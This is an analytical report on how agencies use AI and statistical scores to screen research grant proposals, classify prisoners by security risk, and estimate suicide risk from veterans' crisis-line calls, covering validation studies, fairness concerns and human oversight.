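A British research network has tried using AI to judge whether projects are any good, which none of the screens so far does. It did so with less human involvement than any of the American agencies admit to. The network, CRANE, works on cybersecurity, is led by Oxford University's computer science department, and has £6 million from one of UKRI's research councils, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* reported that AI had rejected half the proposals in a funding call before any person saw them.

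The call was apparently the one that CRANE (2026) announced in June, with about £580,000 for pilot projects of up to nine months. That was enough for 11 awards at the £50,000 maximum, or more if some were smaller. In the call document, CRANE warned applicants that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals". It also promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that members of an award panel would make the final ranking decisions.

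Each of those statements could be literally true of what happened. Half the proposals never reached a reviewer, so there was no review for anyone to be accountable for, and the panel could rank only what was left. But an applicant who read that paragraph in June would surely have expected a person to look at her proposal. (One of the research topics in the same document was how to avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and keep meaningful human control.)

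CRANE published seven assessment criteria. If the AI applied them, it had to make some fairly easy judgements, such as whether a project was about cybersecurity, and some very hard ones, such as whether its contribution went beyond existing work. A screen limited to the easy judgements would have been far easier to defend, but it might not have removed half the applications, because most applicants to a specialist network know what the network is for.

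The call document gave rejected applicants no route of appeal, and CRANE kept discretion over the final decisions. Complaining in public worked. By 5 October CRANE had committed to redoing the review of all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). That remedy is generous, but it cuts into a tight schedule, since the projects were supposed to start between October and December and finish by June. It also depended on publicity, and cybersecurity academics are better placed than most applicants to draw attention to a problem with software.

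The second review will give CRANE an unusual chance to compare the AI's rejections with human judgements of the same proposals. CRANE promised in its call document to keep a record of the decision-making until March 2030, so it could publish how many of the proposals the AI rejected went on to win funding. If only one or two did, the triage would look much less alarming than it did in the headlines. If the AI had rejected about half of the eventual winners, it did no better than chance.

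UKRI has been more careful than the network it funds. It wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031, and its plans from October 2026 include letting its own staff reject weak applications at the outset. For AI, it plans to start with a retrospective trial that compares a model's conclusions about past applications with the funder's actual decisions, so nobody would lose a grant if the model did badly.

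Funders can also save time without AI. In a UKRI pilot, having applicants assess one another's proposals cut the wait between deadline and decision by 53 to 65 percent, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. A weakness of this method is that applicants judge their competitors, but a person reads every proposal.

### Foreign links and scholarship essays

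Graham (2026) reports in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* that the US Department of Transportation instead uses AI to search for links between research grant applicants and potential foreign adversaries, as part of deeper background checks on people and organisations. These checks target the applicant rather than the proposal, so rewriting the project description won't help anyone who is flagged.

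Whether a researcher has a link to a given university, such as a past post there, is a more factual question than whether her project relates to DEI. If the software has confused her with someone of the same name, she can prove the mistake with documents, but only if the department tells her about the match. Such mistakes are most likely for people with common names, many of them Chinese. Deciding which links count takes more judgment. Scientists often write papers with colleagues abroad, so a search that counts every co-author as a link will find links nearly everywhere. A human check is most useful for this decision, provided the reviewer knows how research collaboration normally works.

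At HHS, another agency plans to use generative AI on essays by students applying for National Health Service Corps and Nurse Corps scholarships. The tool, "Scholarship Insight", would "do the first cut at scoring", according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, and was not yet in use when the department compiled its inventory. "First cut" could mean that people then score every essay themselves, in which case the AI's score would be one of several, though it might influence the others. It could also mean that people read only the essays the AI scored well, in which case the tool would work much like CRANE's.

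HHS is well placed to test this tool before using it, because human reviewers have presumably scored essays from earlier years. If the tool scored essays poorly, students would have little recourse, because the department has not labelled it high-impact and the federal requirements for human review and a chance to appeal would therefore not apply.

A companion tool would review documents that determine whether clinics and other sites are eligible to employ members of the two corps. This is probably the least troubling of these uses. Almeida (2026), in *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, separates formal eligibility, such as deadlines and mandatory forms, from "interpretative compliance", a grey zone between eligibility and merit. AI is well suited to checking formal eligibility because the rules are explicit and anyone can check the result. Deciding whether a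 foster care program promotes an ideology is highly interpretative, even though the DEI screens resemble eligibility checks in that they end in a flag for non-compliance.

### The White House proposal to vet grants against its priorities

Political vetting may soon be routine for American grants. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to have senior appointees review discretionary awards for consistency with the administration's priorities. In 2026 the White House proposed a rule with a similar aim. It was still a proposal in mid-September, when the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published a report against it. A proposed rule has no legal force until the government has considered public comments and issued a final version.

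The case for vetting starts from the fact that choosing what to fund is political, whoever does it. Almeida, who is mainly worried about AI, points out that funding decisions favour some technologies and regions over others, so evaluation helps to set policy as well as measure quality. Expert reviewers can judge which of two cancer proposals is better designed, but nobody elected them to decide how much to spend on cancer. A published rule would also improve on what happened at the NEH in one respect, because applicants could read the priorities before deciding whether to apply.

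Critics think the rule would let politics influence decisions that should be based on merit. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration’s Plan To Politicize Federal Grants* (2026) that the rule would open every federal grant to politically motivated decisions and would violate the laws on rulemaking and Americans' constitutional rights. A more practical worry is that research projects often outlast the administration that funded them, so a scientist planning five years of work can't know what the priorities will be in year four.

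Both sides have a point, but they tend to underrate how much the timing and precision of the priorities matter. It is normal for an agency to announce in advance that it will fund less work on one disease and more on another. But if it checks finished applications for conflict with "priorities" in general, the checker has nearly as much freedom as Fox had.

Any agency that must vet every award will be tempted to let software do the initial screening. The 2025 order tells appointees to use their own judgement and not routinely defer to the recommendations of others, meaning peer reviewers. It would be odd if they then deferred to a language model. Once applicants know that certain words attract flags, they will leave them out, and the screening will increasingly catch those who are honest or badly advised.

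### Testing whether a language model judges proposals consistently

A language model can give different answers to the same question because the software usually picks each word with some randomness. This matters most for proposals near the cutoff. Suppose a model scores 200 proposals and the funder drops the lower half. If a second run moved 15 proposals from the top half to the bottom and another 15 the other way, the results for 30 applicants would depend on which run the funder used. Running the model several times would reveal this, which an average accuracy figure wouldn't, and the funder could then send the proposals that crossed the cutoff to a human reader.

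A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. UKRI's Metascience Unit, which studies how research funding works, is paying for a more thorough test through a £106,078 grant to a team from the Open University, Sheffield and Salford, according to the Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*. The researchers are trying language models in four roles: screening out weak proposals at the start, acting as a third reviewer, combining other reviewers' opinions, and scoring single criteria such as originality. They planned to measure how consistent decisions are, how long they take and how much work is left for reviewers, and to deliver a blueprint for funders by October 2026.

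The team has rare access to unfunded applications as well as funded ones. This matters because a model tested only on funded applications could approve everything and appear perfect. Tests on past applications still have two weaknesses. They compare the model with the decisions of earlier panels, which disagree with each other and have their own habits, so a model could score well by learning to prefer famous universities. Unfunded applications also have no better benchmark, because a project that never got money produced no results to judge it by.

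The other weakness is leakage. A model trained in 2026 may have been trained on papers from a project funded in 2022. If it rates that project's proposal highly, the rating may reflect those papers rather than an ability to predict success from the proposal, and next year's applications will have no such papers. Researchers can reduce the problem by using proposals too recent to have produced papers, or an older model trained before the papers came out.

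Vague political criteria call for a different, inexpensive kind of test. An agency could take a few hundred applications, change only the group that each one serves, and see whether the flags change. This would detect differences like ChatGPT's treatment of Chinese American veterans and veterans in West Texas, although those were separate projects and so not a clean comparison. The agency could also ask whether DEI is a project's main purpose, rather than whether the project relates to DEI at all. If the number of flags falls by three-quarters, most of the original flags resulted from the wording. ACF could run both tests on applications it already holds.

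## Predicting misconduct to place prisoners

Researchers have tested prison classification scores against disciplinary records for decades. These tests are hard to interpret because a score also determines where a prisoner will live, and a harsh prison may change how he behaves.

The inventory's description of BRAVO Classification, as FedScoop quotes it, mentions "statistical techniques" but gives no factors or weights. The Bureau of Prisons has published much more about the points system it uses to place people, which assigns a security level based on information in a person's intake file.

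### How the federal points add up

The Federal Bureau of Prisons sets out the system in a manual. The figures here come from the 2019 edition, which the bureau amended in 2025 and again in May 2026. After a court sentences a defendant, staff at an office in Grand Prairie, Texas, enter facts from the court's judgment and the probation officer's report into a database called SENTRY, which adds up the points. The bureau says the staff ordinarily choose a prison within three working days of receiving the papers, so a prisoner usually has a security level before anyone at the prison has met him.

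Take a 24-year-old man with no earlier convictions, whose offence the bureau rates as moderate. He has no high school diploma and isn't studying for one, he has abused drugs within the last five years, and he has been in jail since his arrest.

| Item | Possible points | This man |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of current offence | 0 to 7 | 3 |
| Criminal history | 0 to 10 | 0 |
| Past violence | 0 to 7 | 0 |
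| Past escapes | 0 to 3 | 0 |
| Charges or sentences waiting elsewhere | 0 to 7 | 0 |
| Age | 0 to 8 | 8 |
| Education | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| Recent drug or alcohol abuse | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Voluntary surrender | −3 or 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 14 |

For men, a total of 11 or less means minimum security, 12 to 15 means low, 16 to 23 medium, and 24 or more high. This man goes to a low-security prison. If he had been 25, his age would have counted for four points instead of eight, and his total of 10 would have put him at minimum security. Even at 24, he would have qualified for minimum security if the judge had let him travel to prison on his own after sentencing, because that takes three points off. A defendant kept in jail throughout the case can't get this deduction, so the score partly depends on an earlier bail decision.

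The cutoffs are different for women. Up to 15 points is minimum security, 16 to 30 is low, and 31 or more is high, with no medium level. A man with 24 points therefore goes to high security, while a woman with the same total goes to low.

Most studies find that young prisoners break more rules, which supports giving weight to age. But age can still outweigh everything else, as it does in the example. The bureau seems to have anticipated this. When it added age to the form in 2006, it also encouraged staff to consider a lower placement for anyone whose placement was largely due to age.

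Other items depend on how staff read documents. For the current offence, they score the most serious behaviour on file, whatever the crime of conviction. A man who seriously injured someone but pleaded guilty to simple assault gets the full seven points. For earlier violence, staff consider only acts with a finding of guilt and count only the one that scores highest. Recency weighs heavily, so a simple assault three years ago is worth five points, while a homicide twenty years ago is worth two.

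### Mandatory rules, overrides and reviews

The manual also has Public Safety Factors, which set the lowest security level allowed, whatever the score. A man with more than 10 years left to serve must be held in at least low security. With more than 20 years left, he must be in at least medium, and with more than 30, in high. Non-citizens can't go to minimum security unless the immigration authorities have decided against deporting them. Most of these factors can be waived, but only with the approval of the administrator of the Texas office.

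Several of the factors have little to do with misconduct and are there to keep certain people out of prisons where inmates have access to the community. The final level therefore combines prediction and policy, and evidence that the score is accurate does not show whether the floor for non-citizens is sensible.

Officials can override the result for other reasons too. A judge may have recommended a particular prison, the right kind of prison may be full or too far from home, or the prisoner may need medical care. The administrator can also decide that a prisoner is a greater or lesser security risk than his points indicate, which normally moves him up or down one security level.

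A prisoner's behaviour starts to affect the score at his first custody review, about seven months after he arrives, and later reviews follow at least once a year. Staff give points for disciplinary record, participation in programmes, family ties, the share of the sentence already served and "living skills". A higher total is better, and a table converts it into an adjustment to the original score. A man with an original score of 17 and a poor review total of 11 has three points added, which leaves him at 20 and still in medium security.

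Even the best possible record of behaviour takes only three points off a score of 24 or more, so a man who starts with 27 can't leave high security through good conduct alone. His original score would have to fall, as it does when he turns 25, 36 and 55, or an official would have to override it. The "living skills" item also depends largely on impressions. The top mark goes to someone who has a good rapport with staff and strikes them as a "model inmate".

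### What a security level changes

Federal minimum-security prisons have dormitories instead of cells, no fences, and considerable freedom of movement. High-security prisons have lethal electric fences, long hours in cells, and escorts for most movement (Greenberg 2026, *The Attorney General as Prison Executive*). Violence is unusual in minimum-security prisons, while a larger share of inmates in high-security prisons are dangerous. A difference of a point or two can put someone near a cut-off score in very different conditions for years.

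A prisoner's custody level can also affect what he can do with his time. In New Mexico, which has four levels, 49 percent of prisoners who scored at the lowest level entered a programme such as adult education within six months of classification, compared with 23 percent at Level III and 5 percent at Level IV, according to the *New Mexico Corrections Department (NMCD) External Classification Validation Study*. Some of that difference may come from the prisoners' own choices, but access to programmes also varies by level. Because New Mexico gave points for programme performance when it reclassified people, a placement in strict custody could make it harder to earn a move to a lower level. The researchers recommended removing the item or measuring it properly. The federal form has a similar item, but it gives some credit to people on official waiting lists.

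A federal prisoner has raised a related complaint in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts. The bureau gave him a Public Safety Factor for the severity of his drug offence, and he says it rules out a lower-security placement and certain rehabilitation programmes.

Classification can delay release. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform, a Michigan advocacy group, described a young man who did not get parole because the prison system still listed him as a gang member. Staff reassessed him and found that he had left the gang years earlier. He then joined a programme and went home, according to Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026). The original prediction may have been reasonable, but nobody had updated it.

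### Whether BRAVO is in use

The inventory is the obvious place to check whether BRAVO is running or still in development, but its entries can be hard to interpret. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* page, which introduces the 2024 edition, describes any such inventory as "always a work in progress". The 2025 edition, for example, lists PATTERN, a separate federal score for the risk of reoffending, as "agentic" AI in use since July 2025. "Agentic" normally describes software that carries out tasks by itself, but PATTERN is a points score that the department published in 2019. The entry may describe new software built around the old score, or someone may have picked the wrong label.

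The accounts of BRAVO most likely conflict because they describe different things. The bureau already places people by a score, and has used the present form of that score since 2006. The name isn't new either, since it appears in Justice Department documents on the design of PATTERN in 2019 as that of an instrument the bureau already had. It is unclear whether a newer statistical model has replaced the hand-scored points or is waiting to do so. For a prisoner arriving today, the difference may be small. But if the bureau is changing the model, it should publish the new weights and cut-offs as it did the old ones, because people could miss a considerable change in who goes where if the name stays the same.

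### Minnesota's automated score and New Mexico's points

In June 2024, Minnesota's corrections department began using a newer model, the Minnesota Severe and Frequent Estimate for Discipline (MnSafeD). It calculates scores from existing records without anyone filling in a form, and is meant to produce a new prediction every six months.

The method in *The Development and Validation of a Classification System* (Duwe, 2019) is regularised logistic regression. Logistic regression is a standard way to calculate a risk score's weights from past cases. The regularised version penalises large weights, so a factor must noticeably improve the predictions to count for much. This makes the model less likely to learn chance patterns specific to the group in the data.

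Duwe fitted separate models for men and women, using records of 35,506 men and 3,849 women who left Minnesota prisons between 2006 and 2011. He tested the models on cases he had not used to fit them. One version of this test splits the records into equal parts and checks the model on each part after fitting it on the others. The average AUC was 0.836 for men and 0.832 for women, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

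That is a strong result, though the people in the data had left prison at least 12 years before the tool went into use. Drugs, gangs, staffing and disciplinary rules all change over such a period. *Advancing the Prediction of Prison Misconduct*, published in November 2025, takes up the revalidation needed after such a gap.

New Mexico's classification tool dates from 2003. Officials chose its cut-offs using professional judgement, and nobody had validated it before the study of March 2024. The researchers looked at whether prisoners broke any rule within six months (46 percent did) and whether they committed serious violence (6 percent did). For men, the AUC of the intake score was 0.58 for any misconduct and 0.59 for serious violence, only a little better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

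The individual items help explain why. Age, gang membership and past violence in prison predicted misconduct reasonably well. Escape history and the severity of the current conviction, which was worth up to seven points, added very little. The item for alcohol and drug abuse actually measured drug trafficking. Anyone with access to the department's records could have discovered most of this years earlier. New Mexico's tool for later reviews did better than this one for women, with an AUC of about 0.7, but hardly better for men.

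Other factors besides Minnesota's statistics could explain part of the difference between the two states. Duwe predicted severe and frequent misconduct, which may be easier to tell apart from good behaviour than a single minor violation. He also tested his model on people from the same years as the people he used to build it. The New Mexico researchers had to leave out 52 percent of intake records because overrides had sent those people to a level that didn't match their score. Still, a department that chooses its weights by judgement and doesn't check them for two decades is likely to get a result similar to New Mexico's.

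In Britain, the Ministry of Justice announced an AI violence predictor in July 2025. It uses factors such as a prisoner's age and past involvement in violent incidents in custody. The ministry wants officers to use it to judge the threat on a wing and to step in or move people before violence starts. These interventions will make the predictor hard to evaluate, because if officers move a prisoner and no violence follows, the prediction may have been wrong or the move may have worked.

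### Separating the prisoner's risk from the prison's effect

The same problem affects intake scores. In the usual validation, staff score people on arrival and send high scorers to strict prisons and low scorers to relaxed ones. Researchers then check whether the high scorers broke more rules. Even if they did, the score may not be accurate, because the same pattern would appear if the score measured nothing and strict prisons made people behave worse.

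The opposite error can also occur. A prisoner who spends most of the day in a cell has fewer chances to hit anyone, so a strict prison could hide a risk that the score had correctly identified. The New Mexico researchers counted only violations of which a prisoner was found guilty, so their data omit assaults that no officer saw or that an officer dealt with informally. A prison with more officers watching will tend to record more misconduct even if the inmates behave the same.

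*Endogeneity in prison risk classification* (2013) is a federal study designed around the first of these problems. ("Endogeneity" here means that placement affects the behaviour the score is supposed to predict.) The researchers followed a group of new prisoners into more than 100 federal facilities. If placement had followed the score exactly, everyone in a given prison would have had a similar score, and the researchers could not have separated the person's influence on behaviour from the prison's. But overrides put some prisoners in facilities that didn't match their scores. For example, a shortage of beds might put a man with a low score in a stricter prison, alongside men whose scores had placed them there.

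The researchers first estimated how well scores predicted misconduct across all prisons together. They then used fixed effects, a method that compares people only with others in the same prison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of low scorers and 30 percent of high scorers across the whole system break a serious rule. A gap of only 5 points within each prison would mean that most of the 20-point gap comes from differences between prisons, while a gap still close to 20 points would mean that the score measures differences between people.

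They found that part of the apparent accuracy of the bureau's score came from the facilities. The rest remained after the comparison, so the score has some predictive value, but an ordinary validation would have overstated its accuracy. The method also partly corrects the recording problem, because people in the same prison live under the same officers. It can't correct for officers who watch a man more closely because they know his score. The method needs overrides made for reasons unrelated to risk, which probably include a bed shortage but do not include a hunch that somebody is dangerous.

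New Mexico's overrides allow a rougher version of the same comparison. Prisoners who scored at Level I and stayed there averaged 0.94 recorded violations, those who scored at Level I but went to Level II averaged 0.56, and those who scored and lived at Level II averaged 2.41. Low scorers did not become frequent rule-breakers in Level II prisons, which fits badly with the idea that harsher prisons cause misconduct, at least at that end of the scale. But the most common reason for moving people up from Level I was their medical or mental health needs, and people with such needs may differ from other low scorers in ways that also affect their behaviour.

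Random assignment avoids that doubt, and California once came close to it while testing a new scoring system around the turn of the century. The state assigned prisoners by chance to the old or the new version, so 561 men with Level III scores went at random to either a Level III prison or a much less secure Level I prison. Scott Camp and Gerald Gaes reported in 2005 that the two groups were equally likely to commit misconduct. In a later paper they found that the men sent to Level III returned to prison after release at a rate 31 percent higher than those sent to Level I, which suggests that the extra security may have made outcomes after release worse.

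Where nobody will agree to assign prisoners by lottery, researchers can instead compare those just above and just below a cut-off score. A man with 23 federal security points and a man with 24 are almost the same on paper, but one goes to medium security and the other to high. If their later lives differ sharply, the prison is a likely cause. Keith Chen and Jesse Shapiro used this approach on federal security scores in 2007. They found that people in higher security were no less likely to reoffend than those in minimum security, and if anything more likely, though their sample was too small for a precise estimate. The comparison works only if staff can't nudge a score across the line. It also applies only to people near the line, so it can't show what would happen if a prison service moved its most violent men into dormitories.

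The California experiment and the federal study don't fully agree about misconduct, and the New Mexico researchers describe the earlier findings as mixed. The California and federal results may both be right for the prisons studied, but neither gives much support to placing borderline cases in the stricter prison to be safe.

Michigan began a pilot of a new classification system in selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026, aiming to cut the risk of future violence by 30 percent, according to Daily Press. To show that the system reduced violence, the corrections department would need more than a fall in recorded assaults at those prisons. It would also need similar prisons that kept the old system for comparison, and some assurance that officers in both groups were recording assaults in the same way.

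### Race, sex and Indigenous status

The federal form has boxes for race and ethnic origin, but neither carries points. Other items can bring racial differences in indirectly. Criminal history reflects past policing as well as past behaviour, and education and bail both depend partly on money. Removing every such item would leave very little to predict with, so the useful test is whether people of different groups with the same score go on to behave in the same way. (Other tests of fairness can give conflicting answers when groups differ in their rates of misconduct.)

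In New Mexico, researchers found that Hispanic prisoners had more recorded violations overall than white, Black and Native American prisoners, after adjusting for several other factors, but they found no significant differences by race or ethnicity in serious violence. Unequal enforcement could explain this pattern, because officers have much more discretion over whether to write up a minor violation than a stabbing. However, serious violence was rare enough that the study could have missed a real difference. The researchers recommended serious violence as the outcome to score, and training a prison system's model on that outcome alone would at least reduce the influence of officers' discretion.

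Overrides can affect groups differently even when the score does not. At intake in New Mexico, women, older prisoners and non-Hispanic white prisoners were more likely than others to be placed above their scored level. Native American prisoners were also more likely to be placed above theirs at later reviews. Because 93 percent of overrides were mandatory, the rules, such as those on health needs, are a more likely cause than individual officers' prejudice.

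Prison systems disagree about whether women need their own tool. Minnesota has separate models for women and men. The federal bureau dropped its separate form for women in 2006 but kept separate cut-offs, and the New Mexico researchers concluded that one form was enough for both sexes. Part of the difficulty is that only 17 women in the New Mexico intake sample scored at Level III and none at Level IV, so the researchers could not tell whether the upper levels meant anything for women.

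Small numbers are an even greater obstacle for Indigenous prisoners. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, arguing that nobody had shown that they worked for Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), most of the Supreme Court judges agreed that the service had broken a law requiring it to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The service had known about the concern for years but had kept using the tools without finding out whether it was justified.

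The court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims because the evidence did not support them. The decision is more useful to other prisoners because it makes the prison service responsible for checking that its scores are accurate, even without a finding of bias. A prisoner can hardly ever prove that a score is inaccurate for his group, because the service holds the data.

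A requirement to check the scores' accuracy by race and ethnicity can be hard to meet when a group is small. New Mexico's intake sample included 377 Native American prisoners. If 6 percent committed serious violence, as in the sample as a whole, there would be about 23 cases, which is too few for a reliable AUC. A state could combine more years of records or pool its records with neighbouring states. The New Mexico researchers recommended this check but did not report doing one.

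### PATTERN and the risk of reoffending

Federal prisoners have a second score, which people often confuse with the security score that affects where prisoners are held. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the bureau to assess each sentenced prisoner's risk of reoffending and to recommend programmes that could reduce it. Prisoners who take part in these programmes can earn time credits, according to the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026). PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) supplies the risk score, which affects how soon some people leave prison.

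Misconduct in prison predicts reoffending, but a prisoner can be a high risk for one and a low risk for the other. A man who fights constantly at 30 and won't be released until he is 75 is a serious problem for the prison but probably a small one for the public afterwards. Using PATTERN to choose his prison, or his security score to judge his risk after release, would be a mistake.

The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, has commissioned regular reviews of PATTERN. One from December 2021 found AUC values between 0.7 and 0.8, which is respectable for this kind of tool. It also found that, relative to white prisoners, PATTERN overpredicted reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners in some groups. Some of the errors for violent reoffending were in the opposite direction. These reviews have one advantage over studies of misconduct, which is that reoffending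 happens outside prison, so the records depend on the police rather than on prison officers.

### The case for scores over staff judgement

Despite their faults, scores have to be compared with what would replace them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of human behaviour and health and found that statistical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate on average than those of trained professionals. Few of the studies concerned prison placement, and a tool as weak as New Mexico's might not predict misconduct better than an experienced officer. But a points table is more consistent than an officer reading forty files a week, who will be stricter on some days than others.

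Prisoners can also challenge a published table more easily than an officer's judgment. A prisoner who knows that a missing diploma counted two points against him can ask for the certificate, but he has nothing to correct if an officer merely thinks he looks like trouble. Minnesota's automated score should be at least as consistent as a hand-scored form, but prisoners will find it easier to challenge only if the department tells them what went into it.

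The federal system moved in the opposite direction in May 2026, when the bureau changed its manual to let the attorney general personally decide where a prisoner serves a sentence, whatever the score. *Prison Policy Gives Trump Administration New Way to Punish Enemies* (Neff, 2026) reports that the change won't affect most of the 153,000 people in federal prisons but could affect those with political connections. Attorney General Todd Blanche told senators that he would make placements on "legitimate grounds" and not to reward or punish anyone's politics. Greenberg argues that a neutral, bureaucratic process is a better safeguard than such assurances because it keeps the country's chief prosecutor out of decisions about how harshly an individual lives in prison.

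His main example is Ghislaine Maxwell, whom a jury convicted of sex trafficking a minor. The manual requires sex offenders to be held in at least a low-security prison unless officials waive the rule, yet the bureau moved her to a minimum-security prison shortly after Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, had interviewed her. The bureau attributed the move mainly to her safety and denied any political influence. Greenberg doesn't believe this, partly because the score doesn't include a prisoner's own safety. But the manual lets officials depart from the score to separate people who need protection, which weakens his argument. Officials would still have had to waive the rule on sex offenders, and outsiders know to ask about the waiver only because the rule is public.

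## Assessing suicide risk from crisis calls and health records

At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), responders on the Veterans Crisis Line listen for suicide risk in anyone who calls, while REACH VET, a ranking tool in use since 2017, looks for it in the health records of existing VA patients. The planned crisis-line software would apply statistical prediction to the calls as well.

### A call to the Veterans Crisis Line

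Veterans reach the Veterans Crisis Line by dialling 988, the national suicide hotline, and pressing 1. The line received about 3.8 million calls, chats and texts in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, 83 percent of them calls, according to GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025). Responders answered 99 percent of the calls, after a median wait of eight seconds. Because callers hardly have to queue, software that moved the most urgent ones to the front would help little.

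The responder has to ask about suicide directly. The line's standard accepts "Are you thinking of suicide?" but not "you aren't thinking of killing yourself, are you?" The responder also asks about plans and intent, and tries to reduce the danger while the caller is still on the phone. If that fails and the danger is imminent, a social service assistant gives emergency services the information they need to find the caller. For less immediate needs, the assistant can alert a suicide prevention coordinator at the caller's local VA hospital. Hundrup (2025) adds in *Veterans Crisis Line*, her Senate testimony on the GAO's findings, that the caller must agree to this alert.

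Staff called silent monitors listen to live or recorded calls and mark responders' work against 48 standards. The line aims to review 80 percent of its responders at least once every two weeks. With roughly 1,000 responders, meeting that target requires at least about 21,000 reviews a year, equal to about 2 percent of the 1.1 million contacts in fiscal year 2024. In September 2023, monitors found that responders had not successfully asked about suicide plans and intent in about 20 percent of the interactions reviewed. That figure measures whether responders asked properly, not the share of dangerous callers they missed.

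The GAO's main criticisms concern staffing and procedure. The line has a special unit for people who call very often or who are abusive or threatening. Since March 2024, the phone system has sent these callers directly to ordinary responders when nobody in the unit is free. A year later, 84 percent of ordinary responders lacked the unit's training. Responders on chat often handle two conversations at once while writing up their notes. About half of the responders who answered the GAO's survey said they felt burnt out, but only 51 percent answered it, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to reply.

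The line had also withdrawn its procedure for telling customers or their representatives when its own mistakes had contributed to serious harm. VA agreed with all of the GAO's recommendations. In *Statement of Thomas O'Toole, M.D* (2025), O'Toole told senators that the department had begun comparing how trained and untrained responders handled the complex calls. Voice analysis wouldn't do much about most of these problems. For example, a responder handling two crisis chats at once mainly needs a colleague to take over one of them.

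### From a recording to a risk estimate

The VA project's title includes "Acoustic-Linguistic Analytics and Social Determinants", meaning analysis of how callers sound, what they say, and circumstances such as housing or income. According to MeriTalk, it is one of 136 VA uses in pre-deployment in the 2025 inventory. It is unclear from the entry, as quoted by Nextgov/FCW, whether the software would run during calls or afterwards. A warning of imminent risk is most useful during the call, but how well an intervention worked could be evaluated only afterwards.

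The entry doesn't explain how the software would reach its estimate either. Studies of other helplines give a fair idea of the steps.

Phone audio is poor, typically with 8,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, several times fewer than a studio recording. For *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used such audio from a hotline in northwest China. They removed the counsellor's channel so that the software analysed only the caller, and trimmed the silence from the start and end of each clip.

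Next, a speech recognition model turns the sound into text. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues did this for calls to Lebanon's national suicide helpline in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026). They cut each call into overlapping pieces short enough for the model, joined the transcripts, and used a second model to remove names and places. They didn't measure how many words the speech recognition model got wrong. Crying, dialect and people talking over each other cause errors, and losing the word "not" could reverse what a caller said about wanting to live.

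Software also measures the sound of the voice. The usual features include pitch, loudness, and small irregularities in both from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans* describes low pitch as a possible sign of a flatter voice. Su and colleagues began with 6,373 such measurements per clip and kept the 50 most strongly related to risk.

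Older programs analyze the words of a call by counting particular ones, but Ma and colleagues gave whole transcripts to large language models and asked a yes-or-no question about risk. They first trained the models on several hundred calls for which they already knew the answer. These models calculate a probability for each word they might produce, so the probability of "yes" can serve as a risk score.

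The VA project would then add linked data, which requires knowing who is calling. A phone number or name could be used to find a health record, and an address to find neighbourhood statistics. If a caller withheld all three, the software would have only the caller's voice and words. The VA would need to make sure that withholding a name did not itself raise or lower the score.

Finally, the software combines everything into one estimate and compares it with a threshold. The estimate's reliability depends on what the developers used as the correct answer for past calls.

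### What the speech studies tested

Su and colleagues started with 525 calls that involved suicide. Two raters with a background in clinical psychology listened to each one. Callers counted as high risk if they had a plan and were acting on it or preparing to within 72 hours, or if they had attempted suicide in the previous two weeks. Callers with suicidal thoughts but no plan counted as low risk. The researchers excluded every call that was unclear or that the counsellor had not assessed properly, which left 164. They took 273 short clips from these calls, each with the caller talking about suicide.

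Their best model classified 75 percent of the test clips correctly and missed 24 percent of the high-risk ones. A simpler set of acoustic features did no better than chance, at 49 percent. The test was small: the published rates imply about 21 high-risk clips, of which the model missed five. It was also easier than real hotline work, because raters had removed the ambiguous callers, the ones responders most need help with, and someone had already found the relevant moments in each call.

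Another possible explanation for part of the result is that the model learned to recognise young voices. Callers aged 12 to 18 supplied 43 percent of the high-risk clips but only 26 percent of the low-risk ones, and the researchers did not control for age. Recognising young voices would not help on a line for veterans, who are all adults.

Ma and colleagues did better using words alone. Helpline operators in Lebanon had recorded callers' answers to the Columbia scale, a set of standard questions ranging from a wish to be dead to a specific plan with intent to act. A call counted as high risk if the operator had noted a method, some intent or a plan. The researchers trained their models on 237 calls and tested them on 60 others, 18 of which were high risk. They also translated the transcripts to try the same calls in English.

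| Model and transcript | High-risk calls found (of 18) | False alarms (of 42 other calls) |
|---|---|---|
| English, trained on helpline calls | 16 | 6 |
| English, without that training | 11 | 6 |
| Arabic, trained on helpline calls | 12 | 3 |
| Arabic, without that training | 0 | 0 |

The trained English model had an excellent AUC of 0.93. The untrained models' results are a reason for agencies to avoid pasting call transcripts into a general chatbot, the way Fox did with grants. But the test included only 18 cases, so the best model's sensitivity is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 67 to 97 percent. The researchers also compared ten trained combinations of large language model and language on the same 60 calls, and the winner of such a comparison usually does somewhat worse on new calls.

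A bigger limitation is that the model was trained and scored against the operators' own assessments. If a caller told the operator that she had a plan, the transcript probably contains both the question and her reply, and the model only had to find them. Such a model could be useful for spotting calls where the written record doesn't match the conversation. The results don't show that it can detect danger that an experienced operator missed, or detect danger before the operator has asked about it. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, a model trained this way can at best reproduce the operators' judgement, including their mistakes.

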